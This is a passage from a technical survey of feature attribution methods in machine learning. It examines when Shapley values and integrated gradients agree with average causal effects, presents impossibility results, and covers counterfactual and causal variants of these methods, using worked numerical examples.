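To see why, suppose a credit score depends only on income, measured in thousands. The applicant earns 50 and has a score of 60, and the baseline is an income of 20. Completeness requires the attribution of income to be 60 minus the score at an income of 20, regardless of how the score changes between incomes of 45 and 55.

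| Attribution of income | Score rises from 45 to 55 | Score falls from 45 to 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 40 at the baseline | +20 | +20 |
| Score of 80 at the baseline | −20 | −20 |

Each of the four models is possible, so we can't tell from the attribution whether earning a little more would help. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because a model may depend on only one of them.

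The general theorem requires a sufficiently rich class of models. For any behaviour near the case, the class must include models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, can represent such functions. The baseline must also include values outside the neighbourhood of the case, though a single training example there is enough. A class of only linear models isn't rich enough, because a linear model's behaviour far away determines its behaviour nearby.

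Bilodeau and colleagues describe the user's task as a statistical test. The user starts from a hypothesis, say that the output rises with A near the case, and considers an alternative, say that it falls. After seeing only the attribution, the user keeps or rejects the hypothesis according to some rule, which may include chance. Specificity is the probability of keeping the hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both refer to the worst model for the rule. The theorem states that for every possible rule

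specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, which reaches this limit. The limit holds because, for any attribution, there is a rising model and a falling model that both receive it. The rule therefore rejects the hypothesis with the same probability q for both models, so its specificity is at most 1 − q and its sensitivity is at most q.

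Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attributions. In recourse, the user compares the average output just above the feature's present value with the average just below it. In the search for spurious features, the user asks whether the output responds at all to a feature such as a watermark on an X-ray. In the worst case, complete and linear attributions are no better than guessing at either task, but the slope at the case always gives the right answer for small enough changes. Bilodeau and colleagues mention an analysis of clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. The theorem shows that this inference isn't safe in general.

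The theorem rules out using a contrast with a distant baseline as a substitute for a slope, but it does not refute the sign property. In the credit example, all four attributions have the correct sign for the change in income from 20 to 50, which is the contrast they are meant to describe. The average causal effect against the same baseline would also be +20 or −20, and it would be just as useless for predicting what happens between 45 and 55.

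### Are realistic models as bad as the worst case?

Bilodeau and colleagues use a calculation and a set of experiments to answer the possible objection that a guarantee for every model is too much to ask of attributions, since training could produce well-behaved models.

The calculation concerns simple models of the form f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If xⁿ averages between ½ and 1 over the baseline, the attribution and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs in 25–50% of the models. The proof also assumes that x averages zero over the baseline, which the statement of the result omits. The percentage depends heavily on this assumption. With n = 2 and baseline values that average 0.8 and have an average square of 0.7, the signs would disagree in only about 6% of the models.

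Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets, on subjects such as wine and credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and explained the predictions for 20 test cases. To find the right answer for recourse, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in both directions and checked whether higher or lower values gave the higher average output. They then predicted this answer from whether the feature's attribution exceeded a threshold, and tried 40 thresholds. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments, both for recourse and for spurious features. Methods based only on the model's behaviour near the test case, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

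The recourse test was harsher than necessary because it used the attribution without dividing by the distance from the baseline. Even for a linear model, this confuses the contrast with the slope, as in the −4 for 2A + B. If the baseline is the mean, a feature with a positive slope has a negative attribution whenever its value is below the mean. This probably explains part of the poor results, and it would also explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with the mean. No value lies below the minimum, so in a linear model the attribution and the slope then have the same sign. This criticism does not apply to the theorem, which covers every rule, including those that divide by the distance.

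Other impossibility results concern different requirements. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no single attribution method can always point towards a useful change and also be robust, meaning that similar cases get similar attributions. Suppose a model accepts values below 9 and above 11. Someone at 9.9 should lower their value and someone at 10.1 should raise it, so an attribution that changes gradually must come close to zero between them, where it gives no direction. Fokkema and colleagues suggest letting a method return several attributions, which here would mean showing both directions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses how correlated features are ranked rather than their signs.

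### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on altered inputs. For recourse, they suggest trying higher and lower values of the feature and comparing the outputs. For spurious features, they suggest trying random values within the range of interest and checking whether the output ever changes.

They also calculate how many runs this takes if the output can't change too abruptly. Suppose the output moves by at most one percentage point for each percentage point of change in the feature, and the user wants to detect a response of at least 1% when the feature varies by up to 5%. According to their formula, each run has a 40% chance of finding the response, so five runs have a 92% chance. For ten features that vary together, they estimate that a 90% chance takes about 20,000 runs.

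In the worst case, the formula overestimates the chance per run. It assumes that the output responds on both sides of its peak, but if the peak is at the edge of the range, half of that region lies outside the range and the chance is only 20%. Eleven runs are still enough for one feature. For ten features together, the chance is about a thousand times smaller than the formula gives, and the number of runs needed grows to more than 20 million.

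Checking features one at a time takes little computation, but the number of combinations grows too quickly to check them all. For total effects, the user still needs a causal model to decide which altered inputs to try.

### When the sign can be trusted

In an additive model, which is a sum of one function per feature, the sign property always holds for the direct effect. If g is the function for A, both the marginal Shapley value and the integrated gradient of A equal g(a) minus the baseline average of g, which is the direct effect D(a). This is true even if the features are correlated. If A influences none of the other features, its total effect on the output equals its direct effect, so the sign property holds for the total effect too.

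Because g may rise and fall, inferring the sign of its slope requires a monotone model, in which the output never falls as the feature rises, or never rises. Banks often require this so that, for instance, more overdue payments never lower the predicted risk of default. Under Sun and Sundararajan's monotonicity axiom, if the output never falls as a feature rises, the feature's attribution must not be negative when its value is above the baseline, or positive when it is below. Integrated gradients satisfy the axiom because they average slopes that are never negative. Baseline Shapley values, which replace missing features with their values in a single baseline case, satisfy it because every contribution has the right sign. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) uses a similar axiom, under which no feature may get a negative attribution if the output never falls along any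 direct path from the baseline to the input.

The guarantee weakens when the baseline is a whole distribution, as it usually is with SHAP. Let A be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, let B independently be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and let a monotone model have these outputs:

| | A=0 | A=1 | A=2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B=0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B=1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The average output is 1.6. Setting A to 1 raises it to 1.8, so D(1) is +0.2. But in a case with A=1 and B=0, the marginal Shapley value of A is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × (0 − 1) = −0.4. The signs differ because 1 is above some baseline values of A and below others, and which comparison matters more depends on B. A feature at its highest or lowest possible value can't have baseline values on both sides, so the signs can't conflict for binary features in monotone models.

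If the features are independent and none influences another, these guarantees also hold for conditional and causal values. When features are correlated, monotonicity doesn't guarantee the sign of conditional values. For example, the model B − 0.2A decreases as A increases, yet A's conditional value is positive when A takes its highest value, 1.

A correct sign also doesn't guarantee that the attribution grows with the feature. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen, 2023) discusses the function ab/(a + b) with a baseline of zero for both features. If b stays at 1 and a rises from 1 to 3, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the integrated gradient of a falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. The baseline Shapley value of a rises from 0.25 to 0.375. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) warns that attributions may fail to reflect monotonicity even when the model is strictly monotone.

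Chen doesn't regard the falling attribution as a serious defect, because users who want to explain a change can choose a baseline that matches that change. For a borrower whose number of overdue payments has gone up since last month, the baseline would be last month's record. If the model is monotone and the borrower's other features haven't changed, the whole change in predicted risk is then attributed to the overdue payments, with the right sign.

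## When an average hides an effect

The zero property and the sign property test whether an attribution agrees with the average causal effect (ACE), which is assumed to be correct. But a feature can have an ACE of zero even if changing it always changes the prediction. The earlier model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent fair coins, A and B, is 1. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when B=0 and lowers it by 1 when B=1, so the ACE of A is zero. The ACE of B is zero for the same reason. Yet when A=1 and B=0, each coin has a Shapley value of 0.25.

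### Is the attribution wrong, or the standard?

One could conclude that the 0.25 breaks the zero property and misleads, but only by assuming that an attribution to A is a claim about what setting A alone achieves, and that whoever sets A neither knows nor controls B. Someone who had to choose one value of A for every case would gain nothing by choosing 1.

The opposite conclusion, that the standard misses a real influence, rests on the premises that a feature has an influence if changing it would change the output in at least some cases, and that an explanation of one prediction may take the rest of the input as given. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, use the same example to reject the ACE as a measure of causal strength. They require that an arrow of zero strength can be deleted from the causal graph without contradicting the distribution of the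 variables. Without the arrow from A to the output, B would be the only cause, and A would tell us nothing more about the output once we knew B. But once we know B, A determines the output completely.

The premises of the second argument fit better when explaining a single prediction, because the user can see that B=0. The first argument still applies to anyone who uses the 0.25 as general guidance about A.

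Whether the ACE is exactly zero also depends on the population. In *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, Jansma (2025) calculates that if each feature equals 1 with probability p, the ACE of either one has magnitude |1 − 2p|, which is zero only at p = ½. The ACE is +0.8 at p = 0.1 and −0.8 at p = 0.9, although the model itself is unchanged. Near-cancellation is probably the more common problem. At p = 0.45 the ACE is only 0.1, but changing A still flips every output.

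Jansma keeps the averages but also intervenes on several features at once. For each set of features, he takes the largest difference in expected output that setting them can produce. With fair coins, this difference is 0 for A alone, 0 for B alone and 1 for both together, so the whole effect is synergistic, meaning only a joint intervention can produce it. With p = 0.1, either feature alone can produce a difference of 0.8, and only the remaining 0.2 is synergistic. The method does not show the direction of the effects, and the number of components grows from 4 for two features to 166 for four.

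### Cancellation between values, groups and paths

The ACE can also be zero when the response is U-shaped. Suppose a model predicts that a household uses 40 kWh of electricity a day at 0 °C, 10 at 15 °C and 40 at 30 °C, because of heating and cooling. The ACE of 30 °C is zero relative to a baseline of 0 °C and +30 kWh relative to a baseline of 15 °C. Either value can therefore be the right attribution on a 30 °C day, depending on the baseline.

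The zero property still holds in this example, because it applies only if the ACE is zero for every pair of values. Testing only one pair could miss the effect, and fitting a straight line would miss it, because the slope would be zero here. *Entropic Inequality Constraints from e-separation Relations in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2021) makes the general point that no single contrast represents the influence of a feature with many values. The number of pairs to compare rises from three with three temperatures to 4,950 with a hundred.

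Checking more pairs does not help if a feature benefits one group and harms another equally. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 60% to 80% in patients with a certain gene variant and lowers it from 60% to 40% in an equally large group without it. The ACE is zero, which is the right answer for a health service that must treat everyone or no one. But if doctors can test for the variant, they can raise overall recovery from 60% to 70% by treating only carriers, a benefit they would miss if they relied on the ACE and rejected the drug.

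Effects can also cancel along different paths. A feature may raise the outcome directly and lower it by the same amount through another feature. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) discusses an example in which no value of the feature changes the outcome, and concludes that any reasonable measure of the total effect must then be zero. This conclusion conflicts with another requirement of Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, under which a set of arrows can have zero strength only if every arrow in it does. If attributions should follow total effects, an ACE of zero is correct in this example, because setting the feature changes no one's outcome. The ACE of carbohydrates in the diabetes model was zero because its effects cancelled in this way.

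### Populations and single cases

The drug changes what happens to individual patients, whereas effects that cancel along two paths within every case change nothing for anyone. To express this difference, let Y₁(u) be the outcome that a case with background factors u would have under do(A=1), and Y₀(u) its outcome under do(A=0). The individual effect is Y₁(u) − Y₀(u), and the ACE is its average over the population. If the outcome is binary, this average is the share of cases in which A=1 produces the outcome minus the share in which it prevents it:

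ACE = P(Y₁=1, Y₀=0) − P(Y₁=0, Y₀=1)

For the two coins, this is 0.5 − 0.5.

An ACE of zero means that the outcome would be equally frequent in a population if everyone had A=1 and if nobody did. The ACE cannot establish that a particular person's outcome would have been different. It is the share of people for whom A=1 would cause the outcome minus the share for whom it would prevent it, and many pairs of shares have the same difference. *Causal models on probability spaces* (2019) calls a feature causal if Y₁ and Y₀ differ with a probability above zero, and gives two possibilities with an ACE of zero, only one of which makes the feature causal. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and harm everyone who would have recovered. In both cases, about half the patients in each arm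 of a randomised trial would recover, however large the trial.

A large ACE doesn't show that a feature made a difference in a particular case either. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which 90% of people get the flu only if they skip the flu shot, 9% never get it, and 1% get it either way. The shot lowers the risk from 91% to 1%, so its ACE is −0.9. Alice gets the shot and still catches the flu. She must belong to the 1%, so the shot made no difference to her. If one person in ten gets the shot, its marginal Shapley value for Alice is still −0.81. That value correctly explains why a model would have given her a low risk, but not why she fell ill.

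*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes research on actual causality, which looks for the causes of a particular event, as a separate field from most causal inference, which estimates the effects of a given cause. Running a model twice on the same case, with different values for one input field, shows whether that change affects the model's output for that case. If Y is a real outcome, nobody can observe both Y₁ and Y₀ (the outcomes with and without the cause) for the same person, so the answer requires assumptions.

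### Comparing whole distributions

One fix is to use the stricter definition from Raskutti and colleagues, under which A has an effect whenever the distribution P(Y|do(A=a)) differs for at least two values of A. Suppose a model always outputs 50 when A=0. When A=1, it outputs 0 or 100 with equal probability, depending on B. The expected output is 50 in both cases, so the ACE is zero, but A determines whether the output is moderate or extreme.

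Information flow, one of the measures that Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues examine, detects such a change. It measures how far the interventional distributions are from their average:

I(A→Y) = Σ over a and y of P(a) · P(y|do(A=a)) · log₂ [P(y|do(A=a)) / P̄(y)]

P̄(y) is the average of P(y|do(A=a)) over the usual distribution of A. If A is a fair coin, the information flow in this example is 1 bit.

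For the two coins it is 0 bits, because the output is 1 with probability ½ whichever value A is set to. Any other comparison of these distributions would also miss the effect, because the mean of a binary outcome determines its whole distribution. Here the means are equal, so the distributions are identical.

Setting B as well, to either value, raises the information flow from A to 1 bit. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues propose a measure that compares the joint distribution of all the variables before and after an intervention corrupts the arrow from A to the output. Their postulates require the strength of that arrow to be at least 1 bit here. Such measures have no sign, so they can replace the ACE in the zero property but not in the sign property.

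### Effects for groups and individuals

A conditional average effect keeps the sign. It is the ACE among cases that share stated characteristics:

ACE(b) = E[Y|do(A=1), B=b] − E[Y|do(A=0), B=b]

For the coins, the conditional effect of A is +1 when B=0 and −1 when B=1, so the attribution of 0.25 to A has the right sign when A=1 and B=0. For the drug, the conditional effects are +20 and −20 percentage points, which is what the doctors need to know.

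This repair requires knowing which characteristics matter and recording them. If a model outputs 1 whenever an odd number of three fair coins, A, B and C, are 1, the effect of A is still zero given B alone or C alone, and is nonzero only given both. Adding characteristics also makes the groups smaller. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, so a study of 10,000 patients would have fewer than ten per group on average. As in back-door adjustment, the characteristics must not be consequences of A.

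If all members of the group have the same values for every other feature in the model, the conditional effect on the output is the individual effect. In *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, Viswanathan and Zick (2021) look for causes at this level because they are more interested in a particular input than in the function as a whole. For the input A=1, B=0, changing A alone flips the output, so A is a cause.

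Individual effects can miss influences that the ACE detects. Viswanathan and Zick discuss two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, where either match alone would have burned it down. If one arsonist had stayed at home, the forest would still have burned, so both individual effects are zero. If each arsonist independently drops a match with probability 0.5, the ACE of each is 0.5. Viswanathan and Zick therefore also allow sets of features as causes, and here the smallest change that saves the forest is to stop both arsonists. They build on a measure by Chockler and Halpern that gives a cause a responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables one must change before the outcome depends on that cause. The responsibility is ½ for each arsonist and 1 for each coin.

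*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that rejects all women and checks the credit only of men. The bank rejects a woman with bad credit. Changing only her gender or only her credit would not alter the decision, because a man with the same credit would have failed the check and a woman with good credit would also have been rejected. Yet the bank never looked at her credit, and most people would say it rejected her for her gender.

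According to Urbaniak and colleagues, average and conditional effects cannot make this distinction because they include every consequence of a change, even a credit check that never took place. Their method holds some facts fixed, such as her not having failed a check. With that fact fixed, a man would have got the loan. The method averages over many choices of which facts to hold fixed, so the result depends on the weight the analyst gives each choice. It also needs a full probabilistic model of how the outcome arises.

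### Explaining the variance

Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, avoid cancellation by squaring the individual changes before averaging them. They take the idea from twin studies, and imagine giving a person a twin with newly drawn genes and the same environment. The more the twins differ on average, the more the genes explain. For a model with independent features, the counterfactual explainability of A is

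ξ(A) = Var[f(A, B) − f(A′, B)] / (2 · Var[f(A, B)])

where A′ is a new, independent draw of A. With the two coins, A′ differs from A half the time, and the output then changes by +1 or −1. The variance of the change is 0.5 and the variance of the output is 0.25, so

ξ(A) = 0.5 / (2 × 0.25) = 1

Coin B also gets 1. Redrawing both coins gives 1 too, so Gao and Zhao assign 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 to the interaction, which means all of the variation comes from how the coins combine. If the model returned A + B instead, each coin would get 0.5 and the interaction would get 0.

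If one feature influences another, Gao and Zhao redraw the random factors behind each feature instead of its value. Suppose a third fair coin determines whether B equals A or its opposite. A and B still look like independent fair coins in the data. But changing A now also changes B, so whether they differ depends only on the third coin, and ξ(A) is 0 instead of 1. An ACE of zero is then correct for the total effect.

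Explainability doesn't show whether an effect is positive or negative, and for real-valued outcomes, even a known causal graph and unlimited data may not determine it. In an example by Gao and Zhao, the outcome is −2 or 0 with equal probability when A=−1, and 0 or 2 with equal probability when A=1. Changing A from −1 to 1 might raise everyone's outcome by 2. Or it might raise half of the people's outcomes from −2 to 2 and leave the other half's at 0. The explainability of A is ½ in the first case and 1 in the second.

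Gao and Zhao choose between such possibilities by assuming that people keep their rank under every intervention, which leaves only the uniform rise. They concede this may be false in practice. Under this assumption, they estimate that sex explains 1.3% to 9.3% of the variance in the logarithm of US incomes, depending on the age group and year. Between a third and a half of that comes from the interaction between sex and education, which a single average effect of sex would not reveal.

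### Necessity and sufficiency

Pearl's probabilities of causation count individual cases without letting opposite effects cancel. Du, Sun and Du (2023), in *Causality-Based Feature Importance Quantifying Methods*, turn them into scores for features. For binary A and Y:

- The probability of necessity (PN) is P(Y₀=0 | A=1, Y=1), the chance that the outcome would have been absent without A, given that both occurred.
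- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is P(Y₁=1 | A=0, Y=0), the chance that A would have produced the outcome, given that both were absent.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is P(Y₁=1, Y₀=0), the share of all cases in which the outcome would occur with A and not without it.

In the coin example, A=1 and Y=1 occur together only when B=0. Setting A to 0 would then change the output to 0, so PN = 1. PS is also 1, because A=0 and Y=0 again imply B=0. PNS is the probability that B=0, which is 0.5. The formula for the ACE subtracts a second term from PNS, which makes the ACE zero.

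These values require knowledge of B. Someone who can randomise A but observes only the outcome gets bounds:

max[0, P(y|A=1) − P(y|A=0)] / P(y|A=1) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(y|A=1), P(y′|A=0)] / P(y|A=1)

where y means Y=1 and y′ means Y=0. For the coins, all of these probabilities are 0.5, so PN may be anything from 0 to 1.

Du and colleagues tested how well a neural network recognised dogs in pictures with and without a covered body part. It recognised 81% of the dogs with visible eyes and 62.5% of those with covered eyes. PN for the eyes therefore lies between 0.228 and 0.463, while PN for the nose lies between 0.107 and 0.30. Du and colleagues conclude that the eyes matter most, but the intervals overlap, so the bounds on PN do not prove it. If the same network had classified both versions of each picture, comparing its two answers for each picture would have given the exact PN.

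The word "sufficient" can refer to one case or to a population. Mothilal and colleagues define sufficiency as the share of all contexts in which setting a feature to its present value gives the present output. By that definition, A=1 has a sufficiency of only 0.5 in the case with B=0, because B would be 1 in half the contexts. In data on incomes and loans, they found that the features SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the model's prediction.

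### Counterfactual Shapley values

Necessity and sufficiency scores for single features can still miss joint causes like the arsonists. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim start from groups of features instead. The natural total effect e(S) of a group S is the actual outcome minus the expected outcome if the features in S had taken the values of a randomly chosen case. Everything not influenced by S stays as it was. If some background factors are unknown, the calculation averages over the values that fit the observed case.

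A counterfactual Shapley value divides the effect of all features among them in the usual way. For the coins with A=1 and B=0, replacing A, B or both leaves an expected output of 0.5. Each of the three effects is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and

φ_A = ½ · e({A}) + ½ · [e({A, B}) − e({B})] = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.25

The marginal Shapley value is also 0.25, but its two parts are reversed, with A contributing nothing when it joins first and 0.5 when it joins after B. The two methods always agree for a deterministic model whose features do not influence one another, because replacing features one by one is the same as adding them in reverse order. They differ when features influence one another or the outcome has unobserved causes. For instance, Alice's flu shot gets a counterfactual Shapley value of 0 instead of −0.81.

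The table compares the coins with the arsonists, where the outcome is 1 if at least one of A and B is 1.

| Measure for A | Exactly one is 1 (case A=1, B=0) | At least one is 1 (case A=1, B=1) |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0 | 0.5 |
| Information flow | 0 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Individual effect | +1 | 0 |
| Counterfactual explainability | 1 | 0.67 |
| Probability of necessity | 1 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.125 |

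The necessity of 0.5 in the last column is an average over cases with A=1. For the case shown, where B=1, the necessity would be 0.

Lee and colleagues propose three desiderata for such explanations. One of them, causal admissibility, requires a zero attribution if changing the feature could not have changed the outcome in any situation that fits the observations, whatever values the other features had. This zero property applies to single cases. It allows a non-zero attribution to A in the coin example, where the ACE version requires zero, and it requires zero for Alice's flu shot, where the ACE version doesn't.

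An explanation that gave every feature zero would satisfy admissibility, so a second desideratum, explanatory power, requires a non-zero attribution wherever any admissible method would give one. The third, normality, requires more credit for unusual causes. A forest fire needs both lightning and oxygen, but people explain it by the lightning because oxygen is nearly always there. If the probability of lightning is 1% and that of oxygen 99%, the counterfactual Shapley values are about 0.985 for lightning and 0.005 for oxygen. The credit for a single fire therefore depends again on the population, because it varies with how often lightning strikes elsewhere.

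Counterfactual Shapley values satisfy explanatory power only in a weak form, because the contributions they average can cancel too. If a feature has a direct effect of −1 and an indirect effect of +2, its value is −1 + ½ × 2 = 0, although its total effect is +1. Lee and colleagues prove that such exact zeros have probability zero among all causal models, but values close to zero remain possible. They propose reporting the variance of the separate contributions next to their average. For the coins, A then has an average of 0.25 and a variance of 0.44. Both numbers are zero only if all of a feature's contributions are zero, but the variance does not show whether the contributions are positive or negative.

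The greater drawback of counterfactual Shapley values is the causal knowledge they require. Lee and colleagues prove that for binary variables, observational data alone give no information about where any counterfactual Shapley value lies in its possible range. Experiments can narrow the range. In one of their tests, a classifier had learned to use the colour of handwritten digits, but every zero was white and so had no hue. Causal Shapley values still gave hue a nonzero attribution for these images. The counterfactual method gave only intervals, but for these images the intervals always included 0.

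## Attribution methods built on causal effects

The simplest way to make attributions agree with the average causal effect (ACE) is to report the ACE as the attribution. Chattopadhyay and colleagues do this for neural networks. Later methods keep the Shapley value or integrated gradients and use interventions to calculate what a feature adds. These methods differ mainly in whether the attributions still add up to the prediction and in how much the user must know about the causal graph.

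### The average effect as the attribution

Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat a neural network as a structural causal model, because it is a set of equations that compute each layer from the one before. Substituting each layer's equations into the next removes the hidden layers and leaves one equation from the inputs to the output. They assume inputs may share hidden causes but do not influence one another. Pixels fit this assumption, because painting over one part of an image does not change the neighbouring pixels. Intervening on one input then leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, so the method measures the same direct effect as changing one column of the data.

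The exact calculation runs the network on every row for every setting of the feature. To save time, Chattopadhyay and colleagues approximate the network by a second-order Taylor expansion around the average input:

E[f|do(A=a)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ · Σ over j and k of Hⱼₖ(μ) · Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ)

Here μ is the average input with a in place of the average of A, and Hⱼₖ is the second derivative of the output with respect to features j and k. The first-order terms vanish because deviations from the average cancel. The algorithm has five steps:

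1. Compute the means and covariances of all inputs once from the training data.
2. Choose evenly spaced settings of A between its lowest and highest value.
3. For each setting, put it into μ, set every covariance that involves A to zero, and evaluate the formula.
4. Fit a polynomial, which they call a causal regressor, to the results. A Bayesian criterion selects its degree.
5. Average the polynomial over the range of A to get the baseline, and subtract the baseline from the polynomial's value at a.

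The paper defines the ACE with the subtraction in the right order, but its description of the last step reverses that order, which would flip the sign of every attribution.

With 10,000 rows and 100 settings, the exact calculation requires running the network a million times per feature. The approximation's computation grows with the number of inputs instead of the number of rows. Another shortcut estimates the second-order term from the outputs at slightly shifted inputs. For a network with four hidden layers that recognises handwritten digits, this shortcut reduced the time per computation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds.

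With the exact ACE, this attribution has the zero property and the sign property for the direct effect by definition, but the approximation can violate both. Suppose the model outputs A·(B⁴ − 1), where B is independent of A and follows a standard normal distribution. The average of B⁴ is 3, so raising A from 0 to 1 raises the expected output by 2. At B = 0, the output is −A and the relevant second derivatives are zero, so the formula gives −1. If the model instead outputs A·(B⁴ − 3), the true effect is zero, but the formula gives −3.

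The expansion also assumes a smooth network. ReLU units are piecewise linear, so a network with only ReLU units has second derivatives of zero almost everywhere. The formula then reduces to f(μ), the output for the average input, and leaves out how the other features vary. One of the networks in the paper uses ReLU units.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues claim that their attributions satisfy all the axioms they list except completeness. The two fair coins are a counterexample to one of these axioms, Sensitivity(a), because changing A alone while B=0 changes the output, yet the ACE of A is zero. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' claim about shifted inputs is sound. Adding a constant to all inputs can change the attributions of a method with a fixed baseline such as zero, whereas the average over a feature's range shifts with the data.

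Some recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, use their own output as the next input. Changing an early input then changes later ones, so the means and covariances from the training data no longer apply. For these networks, the algorithm sets the input at one time step in every training sequence, runs the network forward to generate the later inputs, and computes the means and covariances from the generated sequences. The result is a total effect within the network because it includes the effect through later inputs. The amount of computation again grows with the number of training sequences, but the user can limit the calculation to recent inputs. For a network that predicts flight data, Chattopadhyay and colleagues limited it to about the last 20 seconds.

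### Building indirect effects into the network

For networks without such feedback, Reddy and colleagues add connections among the inputs, using whatever part of the causal graph is known, and train the network in two alternating phases. In one, they freeze the new connections and train the rest of the network on real inputs. In the other, they feed in only the features without known causes, use the new connections to generate the remaining features, and train everything together. A penalty keeps the generated features close to the real ones.

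After training, an intervention on A changes the features that A influences. The method uses the same second-order formula to compute the expected outputs, then calculates the direct and indirect effects from them. It assumes that no hidden variable influences several features. It explains the retrained network, so an auditor cannot use it to examine a model already in service.

The printed procedure updates only the features that A influences directly and leaves all others at their averages. If A causes B, B causes C and the model uses only C, the procedure would give A an indirect effect of zero. The proof that the effects can be calculated covers every feature on a path from A to the output, and the procedure should update all of those features.

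The new connections also predict a single value for each feature, which leaves out the feature's random variation. Suppose the output is B², where B is always 0 when A=0 and is −1 or +1 with equal probability when A=1. The total effect of A on the output is 1. A connection that predicts the average of B would predict 0 for both values of A, so the estimated effect would be 0.

Reddy and colleagues speed up the calculation by storing means and covariances for typical training cases and looking up the most similar one. They also replace each second derivative with the product of two first derivatives. On one set of simulated flights, all the shortcuts together reduced the time from 69 minutes to 1 minute. But the product of first derivatives can give a non-zero attribution to a feature whose ACE is zero. For example, if the model outputs A·B and B has mean 0 and variance 1, setting A to any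 value a leaves the expected output at zero, but the shortcut gives ½a².

### Causal Shapley values and their two parts

Heskes and colleagues begin from the opposite requirement. They consider completeness a sensible demand on any attribution, and keep it by using the Shapley formula with the causal value function. Each contribution then has a direct and an indirect part. Suppose the features in S joined the coalition before A, and the features in R are still missing:

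direct = E[f(x_S, a, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S)] − E[f(x_S, A, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S)]

indirect = E[f(x_S, a, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S, A = a)] − E[f(x_S, a, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The direct part replaces the random A with its actual value a and keeps the distribution of the missing features unchanged. The indirect part then updates that distribution to include the effect of a on the missing features. Averaging each part over all feature orders gives two numbers that add up to the causal Shapley value.

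The direct part is zero for any feature that does not appear in the model's formula. In the example where A causes B and the model outputs B, A's value of 0.2 is therefore entirely indirect. An engineer can use the direct part and a fairness auditor can use the indirect part, so they don't have to agree on what makes a feature irrelevant.

Even with a correct graph, the causal Shapley value of a feature A can have a different sign from A's total effect. In a linear model, A's direct effect counts in full, but an indirect effect through another feature B counts only half, because A joins before B in half of the orders in which features are added. If the effect runs through B and then C, A has to join before both, which happens in a third of the orders. In general, a path through m other features has a weight of 1/(m + 1).

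From this we can tell when a causal Shapley value has the wrong sign. Suppose nothing causes A, its direct effect is −0.3, and its indirect effect through B and C is +0.6. The total effect is +0.3, but the causal Shapley value is −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1. If the indirect effect passed only through B, the value would be −0.3 + 0.3 = 0. The longer the indirect path, the smaller the opposing direct effect needed to reverse the sign.

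Few users know the complete causal graph, so Heskes and colleagues only ask the user to sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and state why the features in each group are correlated beyond what earlier groups explain. The reason can be either a hidden common cause or the features' influence on one another. For predictions of bicycle rentals, they put the long-term trend first, the season second and the weather third. They assumed a common cause for the two season variables and mutual influence among the weather variables.

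To calculate v(S), the algorithm goes through the groups in order and draws values for the missing features given the features in earlier groups. The draw also depends on the known features of the same group if the features in that group influence one another, but not if they have a common cause, because setting one of them would then leave the others unchanged. The algorithm then runs the model on the completed inputs and averages the outputs. In their implementation, Heskes and colleagues assume the features follow a multivariate normal distribution.

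When all features are in one group, this scheme reduces to marginal Shapley values if the group has a common cause, and to conditional Shapley values if the features influence each other. A user who wrongly chooses mutual influence therefore credits features that have no effect, as conditional values do.

When a group of features has a common cause, the published pseudocode draws the missing ones independently of one another, but the theorem behind it requires drawing them from their joint distribution. Suppose A and B agree with probability 0.9 because of a common cause, and the model outputs 1 if they differ. The average output is 0.1, but independent draws would give 0.5, so the attributions would start from the wrong baseline.

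### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye and colleagues, who proposed asymmetric Shapley values, combine the restricted orders with the conditional value function. Heskes and colleagues point out that the choice of orders is independent of the choice of value function. If two features have a hidden common cause, neither has to come before the other, so both orders remain, and the method gives credit to one of the features even if the model doesn't use it. Using the causal value function avoids this.

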